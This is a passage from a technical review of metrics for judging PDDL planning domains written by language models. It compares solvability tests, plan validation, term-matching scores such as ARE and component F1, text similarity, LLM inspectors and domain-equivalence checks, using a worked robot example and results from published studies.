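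Replacing solvability with the reference-plan test does not remove the bias. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, the system has five problems with up to two working plans each. VAL checks the plans in the generated domain, and the language model receives a message about one that fails. One variant searches among several revisions and prefers those with fewer failing plans. With or without this search, the system stops when every plan works. Version A would pass this test immediately, because loosening a domain never invalidates a plan.

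The same paper also tests feedback based on action landmarks, which can reveal missing preconditions. An action landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan. In the ball-fetching task, every correct plan contains move(A,B). Version A's two-action plan does not, so the feedback can include the fact that this action is required. The paper scored each finished domain by testing its plans in the reference domain and the reference domain's plans in it. GPT-5 mini's domains averaged 71 percent with landmark feedback, 64 percent with feedback on failed plans and 54 percent with neither. The gap between the two kinds of feedback is about the size of the statistical error, so it is weak evidence that landmarks work better.

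A more direct remedy is to include plans that ought to fail. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), the language model can receive both working and failing plans when it repairs a domain. Each failing plan is labelled with the position of the action that should be impossible, and all earlier actions must still be possible. One such plan could begin with pick(ball1,B) while the robot is in room A. Version A allows that action, so the plan exposes the fault. However, a person or a simulator must supply the failing plans.

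### The case for planner tests

Solvability is useful despite its bias because, like the parse rate, it needs no reference domain. For UniDomain's thousands of videos, people would have to write the reference domains by hand, which is the work the system is supposed to replace.

Failing the test is also much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a problem file with positive preconditions and goals has a plan in the reference domain but none in the generated domain. By the proof, missing preconditions or missing delete effects can't be the cause. The generated domain must lack an add effect or have an extra precondition or delete effect, as in version B. A developer who sees the failure knows the domain needs fixing and has fewer kinds of error to check for.

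Planners can give a language model some information about why a search failed, though Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a failed search gives none, since the planner has only tried many sequences of actions without success. When a problem is unsolvable, *PDDLCoder* extracts from the planner's log how many facts are reachable, how many actions have impossible preconditions and whether the goal can be satisfied. If the planner runs out of time or memory, however, the model is told only that it did.

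Even simple error messages can help a model revise its files. Kagitha and colleagues had Qwen-3 32B revise its files using feedback from the planner, or from both the planner and a plan validator. On Logistics, a competition domain about delivering packages, the planner's syntax errors alone worked at least as well as feedback from both. On Blocksworld, which is about stacking blocks, adding the validator's feedback gave better results. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

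End-to-end success corrects much of solvability's bias, because planners are good at finding loopholes in a domain. If a missing precondition allows a shorter plan, a planner that minimises length will return that plan, which will fail in the reference. This exposed five of the omissions in the robot domain. The effect is weaker with planners that don't look for the shortest plan. *PDDLCoder*, for example, uses a setting of the planner Fast Downward that returns the first plan it finds, which may not exploit a loophole.

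*SPAR* shows why the extra check is worthwhile. With the paper's full method, the planner solved 257 of the 270 problems (95 percent) using domains written by GPT-4.1 mini. Across all methods, however, reference plans ran in the generated domains more often than generated plans ran in the reference domains. Domains that permit too much would produce this pattern, since they accept the reference plans but also allow shortcuts that the reference domains reject. Solvability and end-to-end success also ranked some prompts differently. For example, adding step-by-step reasoning to the basic prompt increased the number of solved problems but slightly reduced end-to-end success.

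In *PDDLCoder*, 89.6 percent of the plans worked in the simulator, compared with at most 45.3 percent for adapted versions of earlier methods. Language models that wrote the plans themselves, without PDDL, reached up to 74.5 percent. These figures measure whether the plan achieves the goal, which is what a user of the whole system cares about.

### What a working plan leaves untested

End-to-end success checks one plan per problem, and that plan may use only a few of the domain's rules. It doesn't reveal wrong preconditions or effects in actions that the plan doesn't contain. If the domain is missing a rule, the plan may still follow that rule when breaking it would save no steps, as with the ban on moving from a room to itself.

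Domains that forbid too much can also pass. Version B would get a perfect score if every test problem ended with the robot holding a ball. A blocked route can go unnoticed if the planner finds another one that works.

Mahdavi and colleagues note that solving every task does not prove that a domain is equivalent to the original. For a domain called Movie, two of their methods each produced a version whose plans worked for all ten tasks. They also tested whether random action sequences from each version could run in the original, and vice versa. On this test, the version from their simplest method scored only 0.07 out of 1, while the version from a method that tried more candidates scored 0.85. The difference matters when someone reuses the domain, because a new goal may involve an action that no earlier plan contained.

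### When the problem file is at fault

A planner needs a problem file as well as a domain, and in many studies the language model writes both. If the planner finds no plan, the error could be in either file. Jiang and colleagues give an example from Logistics in which the problem file lists the package, truck, starting point and destination correctly but omits the connection between two locations. The truck can't move, so the problem is unsolvable even though the domain is correct.

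A faulty problem file can make a bad domain look better than a good one. Suppose the language model omits the fact that the robot's gripper is free at the start. The planner then finds no plan with the original robot domain, because the pick action requires "free". With a copy of the domain that lacks this precondition, the planner finds move(A,B), pick(ball1,B), move(B,A), drop(ball1,A). This is the correct plan, and it works in the reference domain with the correct problem file. The good domain therefore fails on end-to-end success, while the over-permissive one passes.

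Such errors make it hard to tell how much a published score reflects the quality of the domain. Mahdavi and colleagues count a domain as solved if more than half of its tasks succeed, because they found that the remaining failures came from the problem files. On a domain called Hiking, their simplest method solved none of the ten tasks, although the generated domain differed from the original in very few predicates and random action sequences ran equally well in both. Another method had the same perfect score on random sequences and solved all ten tasks.

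Errors in problem files can also go unnoticed, because a planner may find a plan for the wrong task. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) found that 94.4 percent of GPT-4o's problem files were solvable but only 24.8 percent were correct. Rosa and colleagues applied stricter checks, including a plan validator and a language model as critic, to problems that involve time or numbers. With a worked example in the prompt, 73 percent of the final files passed all the checks, but only 7 percent matched the reference after allowing for different object names. The comparison is strict, so some of the mismatched files may be valid alternatives.

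On three competition domains tested without a worked example, the share of files that passed the checks rose from 40.0 to 41.7 percent after repair, but the share that matched the reference fell from 66.7 to 56.7 percent. False alarms are a likely cause of this drop. Even after repair, 18 percent of the files matched the reference but failed the checks, so the language model was probably being told to change files that were already right.

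Researchers can avoid these errors by using human-written problem files, as Mahdavi and colleagues did when they removed terms from correct domains. A failure then points to the domain or to the planner's limits. But the files work only if the language model receives the predicates used in the reference domain in advance. The benchmark in *PDDLCoder* does not provide them, so its scores always reflect the domain and the problem file together.

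## Comparing actions with the reference, term by term

Comparing each generated action with a correct one covers every precondition and effect, and shows exactly where the two differ. A planner, by contrast, tests only the rules that its plans use, and a failed plan doesn't show which line of the domain is wrong. In early studies of language models, experts made the comparison by hand. Later studies use programs that match each action against its counterpart in a reference domain.

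### Counting errors by hand

In an early example, *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo write three domains, one action at a time. Two of them, Logistics and Tyreworld, are competition domains, and the third, Household, describes a one-armed robot with 22 skills. The models invented their own predicates, so a program could not simply compare the results with existing files. Instead, graduate students who knew PDDL corrected every domain, and the researchers counted the corrections. Typical corrections were adding a missing precondition, removing an irrelevant one and replacing a wrong predicate.

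| Domain | Actions | Parameters and terms | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |

The third column gives the size of GPT-4's domain after correction. The table gives a minimum where the domain was too muddled for an exact count.

Guan and colleagues treat the error count as an approximate distance between a generated domain and its corrected version. The expert corrects the model's own domain, so an unusual but legitimate choice of predicates doesn't count as an error. GPT-4 made one error for every 27 parameters and terms in both Logistics and Tyreworld, but one for every five in Household. Household has stricter physical constraints, and Logistics and Tyreworld, both competition domains, may also have been in GPT-4's training data.

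The error count depends on what the experts accept as correct. When GPT-4 received only minimal descriptions of the Household actions, its domain had about 45 errors, fewer than with more detailed descriptions. But in that case the experts judged only whether the preconditions and effects connected the actions properly, so the lower count doesn't show that less information helps.

Experts can also judge how much an error matters. The annotators used one colour for faults that affect how a domain works and another for minor issues. One minor issue was a precondition that an object can be picked up, in an action that already required the robot to be holding it. The extra effect in version C of the robot domain would also count as minor. GPT-4 made a more serious error in its action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture. The action was over-permissive, like version A, because it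 had no precondition that nothing was stacked on the object, although GPT-4 had already created the predicates for this.

GPT-4 then corrected its errors in response to the experts' messages. With the corrected domains, a planner found valid plans for 95 percent of the Household tasks and all the Logistics tasks. The only failures came from wrongly translated goals, so the experts had apparently missed nothing important for these tasks. But expert review takes time, and Oswald and colleagues object that it is subjective and impossible to automate.

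### Action reconstruction error

Oswald and colleagues replaced the expert's count with a formula, the action reconstruction error (ARE). For a reference action a and its generated counterpart a′,

ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|

Here pre, add and del are the sets of preconditions, add effects and delete effects. The symbol △ stands for the symmetric difference, the terms that are in only one of the two sets, and the vertical bars count them. ARE is therefore the number of missing terms plus the number of extra ones. If a model uses a wrong predicate, ARE counts both the missing term and the extra one, although an expert could fix the error with one replacement.

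Versions A, B and C of the robot domain each have one action with an ARE of 1, although A is over-permissive, B is over-restrictive and C is harmless. ARE can't distinguish them because every term has the same weight.

It can even rank a harmless domain below a faulty one. Suppose a model adds these six terms to the original robot domain:

| Action | Extra preconditions | Extra add effect |
|---|---|---|
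| move | not at-robot(to) | |
| pick | not carry(b) | at-robot(r) |
| drop | not free, not at(b,r) | at-robot(r) |

If each problem starts with the robot in one room, each ball in a single room and the gripper free, these terms make no difference. The robot is never already in the room it is moving to, and a ball it is carrying is never also on the floor. The domain therefore allows the same action sequences as the reference, even though its total ARE is 6. Version A has a total of 1 but produces plans that fail.

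Unlike solvability, ARE isn't biased towards permissive domains. Deleting a needed precondition always raises ARE by one. Removing all preconditions from the drop action gives the robot domain a perfect solvability score on every goal about where balls should be, but it gives the action an ARE of 2. ARE also detects all 15 single omissions from the robot domain without any problem file, whereas the solvability check detected three and end-to-end success detected eight.

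Adding the differences together discards useful information about their direction. In a domain with only positive preconditions and goals, each kind of difference can err in only one direction:

| Difference | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing term | May permit too much | May forbid too much | May permit too much |
| Extra term | May forbid too much | May permit too much | May forbid too much |

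The extra add effect in version C could have made the domain too loose, but it happens to be harmless. Reporting the six counts separately would at least show whether a model tends to write domains that are too loose or too strict.

Oswald and colleagues themselves call ARE a poor measure of quality, partly because some terms make no difference to an action's meaning. Their other evidence comes from an experiment in which seven language models wrote actions for nine domains, with 60 prompts per action. They replaced the original action with each generated one in an otherwise correct domain. They then checked whether sample plans from each version of the domain worked in the other, and plotted the results against ARE.

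The better models produced more actions with a low ARE, so ARE reflects a model's ability to some extent. But many actions with a low ARE still made the domain behave differently from the reference, and many with a higher ARE passed the test.

The first of these findings is more secure, because a plan that works in only one domain proves that the domains differ. Two domains can agree on plans for two simple problems and still be different, so some of the actions that passed despite a high ARE may have had faults that the sample plans didn't reveal. Oswald and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the highest AREs when looking for domains that passed by mistake, though ARE cannot show whether those domains are correct.

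### Component F1

Most later studies report component F1, which Hu and colleagues introduced for generated domains in *TEXT2WORLD*. It combines precision, the share of generated terms that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of reference terms that the model generated. If P is the set of generated terms and R the set of reference terms,

precision = |P ∩ R| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ R| / |R|

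F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The predicates get one score for the whole domain. Parameters, preconditions and effects get a score for each action, and the domain's score is the average over its actions. Only domains that parse are scored.

A little algebra shows how closely F1 is related to ARE:

F1 = 1 − |P △ R| / (|P| + |R|)

The numerator contains the same differences that ARE counts, and the denominator adjusts for the length of the lists. One wrong term therefore matters more in a short list than in a long one. In the three altered robot domains, the affected lists score as follows:

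| Version | List | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preconditions of pick | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| B | Preconditions of drop | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| C | Effects of pick | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |

Version C has the highest score, as it should, but only because its lists are longer. The two lists of effects contain seven terms in total, whereas the lists of preconditions in A and B contain five. If the extra effect wrongly deleted at-robot(r), the robot would be in no room after picking up a ball and could neither drop the ball nor move, but the F1 score would still be 0.86.

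Precision and recall distinguish version A, which has perfect precision but lacks a required term, from version B, which has every required term and one extra. F1 hides this difference by combining the two numbers, and the tables in these studies report only F1. Averaging over actions makes single faults even less visible. Version A has a precondition score of 0.93 for the whole domain, and the same fault in a domain with nine other, correct actions would leave a score of 0.98, even though a planner could use that fault in every plan it finds.

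### When names or types differ

Matching requires knowing which terms correspond. A model that follows the descriptions in *TEXT2WORLD* will use the same predicate and action names as the reference. Oswald and colleagues also supply the predicates, and they have their models write one action at a time, so they know which reference action to compare each one with. They classify a wrong action name as an error.

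The published F1 formulas contain no rule for pairing different names. Suppose a model writes "holding" everywhere that the robot domain has "carry". The two domains behave identically once the problem files use the new name, but a program that compares names literally gives these scores:

| Measure | "carry" renamed "holding" | Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate F1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precondition F1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
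| Effect F1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Total ARE | 6 | 1 |

The harmless renaming scores worse on every measure in the table than a fault that makes plans fail. Renaming an action could score even worse, because a literal comparison would match none of the action's terms.

Even when the names are supplied, an action can legitimately differ from the reference. One reference domain in *TEXT2WORLD* describes a robot that moves around a grid and unlocks doors. Its unlock action has ten preconditions, four of which only state that two of the objects are places, one is a key and one is a shape. A model could declare these kinds as parameter types and leave out the four preconditions. The action would work the same way, but its ARE would be 4 and its precondition F1 would be 0.75. Language models often add types where the reference has none, so this is likely to lower real scores too.

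### What the component scores reveal

Scoring preconditions and effects separately can show which of them models find harder to write. In their comparison of pipelines, Tantakoun and colleagues found that models were better at writing effects than preconditions. After repair, the per-action pipeline averaged 69.8 percent for effects and 64.1 percent for preconditions. They think this is because people usually describe what an action does but don't state many of its requirements.

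In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun and colleagues found the same pattern on newly written domains. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote one action at a time from one-line descriptions, it scored 78.3 percent for effects and 68.9 percent for preconditions. With longer descriptions, which state every fact that an action both requires and deletes, it scored 95.0 percent for effects but only 74.5 percent for preconditions. One likely explanation is that the added text states most of the delete effects but leaves out the preconditions that an action does not delete, such as the robot being in the same room as the ball.

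These gains may be partly due to easier domains. The parse rates for the longer descriptions are all multiples of one sixteenth, while those for the one-line descriptions are multiples of one twenty-fourth. The longer descriptions therefore probably covered 16 of the 24 domains, perhaps without the eight hardest. The gap between effects and preconditions within each set of descriptions does not depend on comparing the two sets.

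### Similarity of the text

The simplest method compares the two files as plain text. Their Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *TEXT2WORLD* converts this distance to a similarity score, where 1 means the files are identical.

Hu and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the longer file, whereas Tantakoun and colleagues divide it by the combined length of both files and subtract the result from 1. Two 1,000-character files that are 200 edits apart are 80 percent similar if the longer length is used and 90 percent similar if the combined length is used. With the combined length, two files of equal length always score at least 50 percent, even if they have nothing in common.

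Small edits can have large consequences in PDDL. The robot domain has about 750 characters, and each altered copy differs from it by at most 14, so all three are at least 98 percent similar to the original. Reordering the actions would lower the similarity much more without changing the domain's behaviour.

Published results confirm that similarity is a poor measure of quality. In *TEXT2WORLD*, none of the domains written by Llama 3.1 70B parsed, but their average similarity before repair was 83.6 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly lower, at 83.0 percent, although 54.5 percent of its domains parsed.

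*AGENT2WORLD* compared several ways of generating domains with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Method | Similarity (%) | Parse rate (%) | Average component F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 82.8 | 45.5 | 38.5 |
| Best of several samples | 84.0 | 54.5 | 49.9 |
| Vote over several samples | 84.2 | 50.5 | 45.8 |
| Single agent with tools | 82.5 | 79.2 | 69.6 |
| Team of agents | 81.0 | 93.1 | 75.4 |

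The team of agents had the lowest similarity of these five methods but by far the best results on the other measures. Hu and colleagues conclude that similarity to the reference text is a weak substitute for a domain that runs and has the right meaning.

Repair can even make a file less similar to the reference. In the whole-domain pipeline, Tantakoun and colleagues found that repair lowered average similarity from 78.8 to 72.9 percent while raising the parse rate by more than 50 percentage points. The study's highest similarity, 84.2 percent, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash's domains before repair, when only a tenth of them parsed. Tantakoun and colleagues call similarity a poor indicator of quality and use it only as a last resort, for files that no parser accepts.

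### The case for matching terms

Similar objections apply less strongly to ARE and component F1, which at least compare units that have a meaning in PDDL. Their main advantage is locating the fault. A term-by-term comparison of version A shows that the pick action lacks at-robot(r), while a drop in end-to-end success shows only that some plans failed. Hu and colleagues scored domains directly for this reason, arguing that planning success rates make specific failures hard to identify.

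Matching also needs no problem files, unlike planner tests, so a missing road or an omitted initial fact can't affect the score. Nor does the result depend on a time limit. Doing without problem files matters for *TEXT2WORLD* because many of its domains come from public code repositories and, as Tantakoun and colleagues point out, have no problem files to go with them. Someone would have to write these files before a planner could test the domains.

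Component F1 can also be computed when a domain uses features that a planner doesn't support. The eight hardest domains in *ALPSBench* include conditional effects, rules that apply to all objects of a kind, and preconditions with alternatives. The planner that Tantakoun and colleagues used to generate large sets of plans could not handle these features, so they ran their main plan-based test on only 16 of the 24 domains, but they could compute component F1 for all of them.

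Matching is less reliable in such domains, however, because the same condition can take several logical forms. "Neither p nor q" can be written as a negated "or" or as two negated facts, and a program that compares these literally will find differences. A matcher would have to convert both actions to a common form, and even that would not show which terms are redundant in the states that the domain can reach.

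### Language models as inspectors

Matching requires a reference domain, which a developer modelling something new doesn't have. A language model could perhaps replace Guan and colleagues' experts by reading the description and looking for wrong terms. *ALPSBench* includes ALPSQA, a test of this skill.

Tantakoun and colleagues altered single actions in eight of their own domains by adding a term, removing one, or adding an effect that wrongly reversed a precondition. They left other actions unchanged. They gave each model a plain-text description, the rest of the PDDL domain and the action in question, but not the original version of an altered action. They created 120 problems and asked nine models about each in three formats, for a total of 360 questions per model.

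The formats were yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, and questions that asked the model to name the faulty term. For most questions, the model also knew what kind of fault to look for. These are the average scores for added and missing terms:

| Format | Added, no examples (%) | Missing, no examples (%) | Added, two examples (%) | Missing, two examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.0 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 75.0 |
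| Multiple choice | 69.8 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| Name the term | 54.9 | 44.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

Missing terms were harder than added terms in the yes-or-no questions. They were also harder when the model had to name the term without examples, though two worked examples nearly closed that gap. An added term appears in the text, but the model has to infer that a term is missing. Multiple choice was easier for missing terms, perhaps because the answers listed candidates that the model would not have generated.

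On the yes-or-no questions, the models raised false alarms far more often than they missed faults. With two examples, 18 percent of all answers were false alarms and 5 percent were misses, and the figures without examples were almost the same. That amounts to flagging about 30 percent of the correct actions and passing about 12 percent of the faulty ones. The models were right about 77 percent of the time, whereas answering "no fault" to every question would have been right 60 percent of the time.

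If a model has a 30 percent chance of flagging each correct action, independently of the others, it will flag at least one action in a correct eight-action domain 94 percent of the time. An automatic repair system would then change a domain that needed no changes. In the pipeline comparison by Tantakoun and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested edits to 81 percent of the actions, and its reviews lowered the precondition scores.

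The strongest models did better at locating faults. In 40 problems that gave no hint about the kind of fault, a model had to decide whether a fault existed, classify it and name the term. The average score was 58 percent without examples, but o4-mini got 75 percent right, and GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 got 72.5 percent. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Checking a whole generated domain is probably harder than checking one action in an otherwise correct file. In the *TEXT2WORLD* trial, a language model that judged whole domains found only 45 percent of the faulty ones. Its agreement with human annotators was barely better than chance, at 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

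The difficulty with missing terms matters most for over-permissive domains, because a solvability check is unlikely to detect a missing precondition or delete effect that the inspecting model overlooks. The ALPSQA scores are only indirect evidence of this risk because they combine missing preconditions with missing effects, including add effects, whose absence a planner often reveals. The scores also do not separate misses from false alarms for each kind of fault. False alarms can also make a domain too permissive, because the writing model may respond by deleting a precondition the action needs.

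## Testing equivalence by proof and by exchanging plans

A term-by-term comparison penalises even differences that don't affect how a domain behaves. Researchers can avoid this by testing whether two domains are equivalent, meaning that they behave in the same way even if their terms differ. A formal proof of equivalence covers every possible problem, but it is available only for a limited range of domains. Researchers who study language models have used a weaker test, which checks whether sample plans from each domain work in the other.

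### Proving equivalence with D-VAL

Shrinah and colleagues define equivalence using a domain's reach set, which contains every pair of states (s, s′) for which some executable sequence of actions leads from s to s′. Two domains are functionally equivalent if some one-to-one matching of their predicates gives them the same reach set, whatever objects the world contains. The same problems are then solvable in both domains, though the plans may differ.

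Version A and the original robot domain connect the same pairs of states as long as the robot starts in a room. But the definition also covers impossible states, such as one where the robot is in no room. In that state, the robot can still pick up a ball in version A but can do nothing in the original. Version A therefore fails to meet the definition because of impossible states, not because of the shortcut that makes its plans useless.

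A program can't list every pair of states, because there are infinitely many possible sets of objects. D-VAL, the tool that Shrinah and colleagues built, compares the structure of the actions instead:

1. A planner looks for redundant actions, whose effects a sequence of other actions can reproduce, and D-VAL removes them.
2. D-VAL checks that the two domains have the same number of actions left.
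3. For each action, it looks for possible counterparts in the other domain with the same number of parameters, preconditions, add effects and delete effects.
4. A constraint solver searches for a way to pair up the actions and predicates that is consistent across the whole domain.

If the solver finds a pairing, the domains are equivalent. If it finds none, they are generally not equivalent, provided no two actions in a domain have similar effects. In the competition domain Elevator, for example, the actions "up" and "down" both move the lift from one floor to another and differ only in their preconditions. For domains like this, D-VAL can prove equivalence but not disprove it.

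Because the solver finds the pairing, the two domains don't need to use the same names. Shrinah and colleagues showed this with Mystery, a competition domain that disguises a transport problem with names such as "craves" and "fears". They first had to adapt Mystery and the undisguised version by hand, for instance by turning some of Mystery's predicates into types. D-VAL then proved the two equivalent and matched "fears" to cargo being in a vehicle. A model that wrote "holding" for "carry" throughout the robot domain would lose points on component F1, but D-VAL would still prove its domain equivalent.

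D-VAL's other requirements are harder to meet. Both domains must have the same number of predicates, with matching numbers of arguments. A robot domain that tracked the gripper without the predicate "free" would fail, even if it worked well. D-VAL also accepts only simple typed domains, so it would not accept the robot domain's rule against moving from a room to itself.

Finally, no action may add a fact that it already requires. Versions B and C both break this rule. In version B, for example, the drop action both requires and adds "free". Someone would have to delete those redundant effects, and the ban on same-room moves, before running D-VAL. It would then find version C equivalent to the original, but would reject versions A and B because their altered actions have a different number of preconditions from the originals.

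Shrinah and colleagues tested D-VAL on 75 pairs of domains, which they made by adding, deleting or altering actions in 13 competition domains. D-VAL returned a result for 60 pairs. The 15 pairs without a result were altered copies of the four domains that had actions with similar effects. The slowest test, on a domain for the card game Freecell, took 42.89 seconds, while tests on Gripper took at most 0.2 seconds.

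The researchers deleted an action from a domain called Hiking and expected the copy to differ from the original, but D-VAL proved the two equivalent. The deleted action drove a tent and a passenger together, and three separate journeys could achieve the same result.

No published study of language models appears to have used D-VAL. Zuo and colleagues built an equivalence algorithm into *Planetarium*, but it compares problem files rather than domains. One obstacle may be that D-VAL requires matching predicates, though this isn't a problem in studies that give the model the reference's predicates. Another may be that D-VAL reports only whether two domains are equivalent and doesn't measure how far a faulty domain is from the reference. Its developers planned to add such a measure.

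A proof from D-VAL also doesn't guarantee that a robot can carry out the generated domain's plans. Suppose the domain has an extra action that picks up a ball and moves it to another room in one step, which the robot can't do. D-VAL would remove the action as redundant and could still prove the domain equivalent to the reference, but a planner would use the action in its shortest plans.

### Exchanging plans

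The test that language-model researchers use is heuristic domain equivalence (HDE), which Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Choose problem files that have solutions in the reference domain.
2. Combine each problem file with the generated domain, keeping the same objects, initial state and goal.
3. Use a planner called K*, which returns many plans in order of length, to find up to k of the shortest plans in each domain.
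4. Use VAL to check every reference plan in the generated domain and every generated plan in the reference domain.

In the 2024 version, a generated domain counts as equivalent only if all the plans work in both domains. Of the three altered robot domains, only version C passes.

Oswald and colleagues treat two domains as truly equivalent if they have the same plans for every problem, which is stricter than functional equivalence. An equivalent domain will always pass the test, but passing doesn't prove equivalence, because the test checks only some of the plans for a few problems.

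### The 2024 results

Oswald and colleagues ran the test on nine domains with 32 actions in total, replacing one action at a time with a generated one. They compared up to 100 plans from each domain on two simple problems. The published percentages are consistent with 20 attempts per action, although the paper describes 60.

They sorted the outputs into four classes. Some had syntax errors. Others parsed but didn't fit the rest of the domain, for instance because a predicate had the wrong number of arguments. The rest produced either a domain that differed from the reference or one that passed as equivalent. The table splits the domains that differed into three groups and gives all results as percentages.

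| Model | Syntax error | Does not fit | Differs: no plan found | Differs: new plan fails in reference | Differs: reference plan fails in new domain | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 2.3 | 18.3 | 51.4 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7b | 16.3 | 20.6 | 47.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13b | 0.8 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70b | 0.3 | 5.6 | 43.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 24.8 |
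| LLaMA-2 70b chat | 10.2 | 12.0 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 21.3 |

The best model, LLaMA-2 70b, wrote valid PDDL that fitted the domain in 94 percent of cases, but only 25 percent of its outputs gave an equivalent domain. These models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but they still show how much a test of behaviour can add to a syntax check.

For most of the domains that differed from the reference, the planner found no plan. Because the study did not allow negative preconditions, the likely causes are missing add effects, extra preconditions or extra delete effects, unless the planner ran out of time. A solvability check would have caught most of the faulty domains from these early models, but it would have missed those where the planner found a plan that failed in the reference.

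Each output has only one label, so the table doesn't show how many domains were both too permissive and too restrictive.

The success rate for whole domains would have been much lower than 25 percent. If each action in a four-action domain independently had a 25 percent chance of being right, all four would be right only 0.4 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher, because some domains are easier than others, so correct actions would tend to occur in the same domains. Oswald and colleagues left testing fully generated domains to future work.

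Adding more detail to the descriptions, such as some of the action's preconditions, made little consistent difference to the LLaMA models but improved StarCoder's results by around 10 percent.

A year later, Vyas, Graux and colleagues repeated the test with 20 newer models in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025). They used the same 32 action descriptions and four rewordings of each, and gave the models no worked examples. Their "solvable" score measures whether an action fits the rest of the domain, not whether a planner finds a plan. For every model, this score was within a few points of the parse rate, while the equivalence score was usually much lower.

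GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large 2 did best. The Llama 3.1 models did badly at every size, largely because of syntax errors such as writing ":preconditions" where PDDL requires ":precondition". A file with that error can't count as equivalent even if the action is otherwise correct, so a low equivalence score doesn't always mean a model misunderstood the domain.

### A graded score

The 2024 test gives the same result to a domain with one bad plan in 200 and a domain with no plans at all. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* replaced the verdict with a score. For each problem,

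HDE = ½ × (a/m + b/n)

Here m is the number of plans from the reference domain, and a is how many of them work in the generated domain. n is the number of plans from the generated domain, and b is how many of them work in the reference domain. If the generated domain has no plans, b/n counts as 0. The domain's score is the average over all problems.

With a single shortest plan from each domain, the altered robot domains score as follows on the ball-fetching task:

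| Version | Reference plan works in the version | Version's plan works in the reference | HDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 (no plan) | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two halves of the score detect different faults. If generated plans fail in the reference domain, the generated domain permits something it shouldn't. If reference plans fail in the generated domain, the generated domain forbids a necessary step or lacks an effect that the goal depends on.

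A domain that accepts every reference plan scores at least 0.5, because the first half of the formula is then at its maximum. If all preconditions and goals are positive, this applies to any domain that differs from the reference only by missing preconditions or delete effects. For example, a domain in which a robot can "drop" a ball in any room without having picked it up still scores at least 0.5, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the domain is right.

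Making a domain too strict can lower its score more than making it too permissive. As long as the planner still finds some plans, a domain with only extra preconditions or delete effects also scores at least 0.5, since all its plans work in the reference. If a problem becomes unsolvable, however, its score drops to 0. Graded HDE therefore keeps some of solvability's bias towards permissive domains. It is debatable whether version A deserves a higher score than version B, because version A's user gets a plan that fails when the robot tries to carry it out, while version B's user learns at once that there is no plan.

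Reporting the two halves separately avoids this problem, and Huang and colleagues do so for their drone domains. They also have a language model write new problem files for each generated domain, with the same initial states and goals as the originals. This lets each domain use its own predicates, but a mistake in a problem file can lower the domain's scores.

A combined score can be hard to interpret. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* reports that one method using GPT-5 nano averaged 50 percent over 20 runs on a newly written domain called "checkers". The standard error was 0, so all the runs must have scored very close to 50 percent.

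The average of 50 could mean that every run produced a domain like version A, which accepted all the reference plans while its own plans all failed, but it doesn't prove it. The method makes this explanation more likely, because it revises the domain until a set of reference plans works. However, a domain would also score 50 if it rejected every sampled reference plan and its own few plans all worked in the reference, or if half the plans worked in each direction.

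### What the sampled plans cover

HDE is more sensitive than end-to-end success because it uses many plans. On the ball-fetching task, end-to-end success detected eight of the 15 single omissions from the robot domain, while comparing the 100 shortest plans from each domain detected 13.

The additional plans help because their detours use rules that the shortest plan doesn't test. If the domain doesn't forbid moving from a room to itself, some of its plans will include move(A,A), which the reference rejects. If dropping a ball doesn't free the gripper, the reference plans in which the robot puts the ball down and picks it up again will fail in that domain. One of the 13 omissions shows up only in plans that continue after the ball has reached room A, which the definition of a plan allows.

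The remaining two omissions are both in the pick action. In one, the robot doesn't need a free gripper to pick up a ball, and in the other, its gripper stays free after it picks one up. Either fault would let the robot carry two balls at once, but a problem with one ball can't reveal this, however many plans the planner returns. The choice of problems therefore matters as much as the number of plans, and the studies used only two problems per domain in 2024 and five in 2026.

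A long list of plans can also contain little variety. On the ball-fetching task, 98 of the 100 shortest reference plans return to an earlier state at least once. On larger problems, the list may contain only reorderings of one plan. For example, if the robot has to fetch five balls from room B, there are 120 shortest plans, which differ only in the order of the balls. A sample of 100 would then test the same rules as a single plan and miss any fault that affects only longer plans.

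The number of plans also affects the graded score. Version A has seven plans with at most four actions, and only one works in the reference. In the other six, the robot picks up the ball from another room. With seven plans from each domain, version A would score 0.57, compared with 0.5 with one plan from each. With 100, it would score between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on which of its eight-action plans the planner returned. Scores based on different numbers of plans are therefore not strictly comparable.

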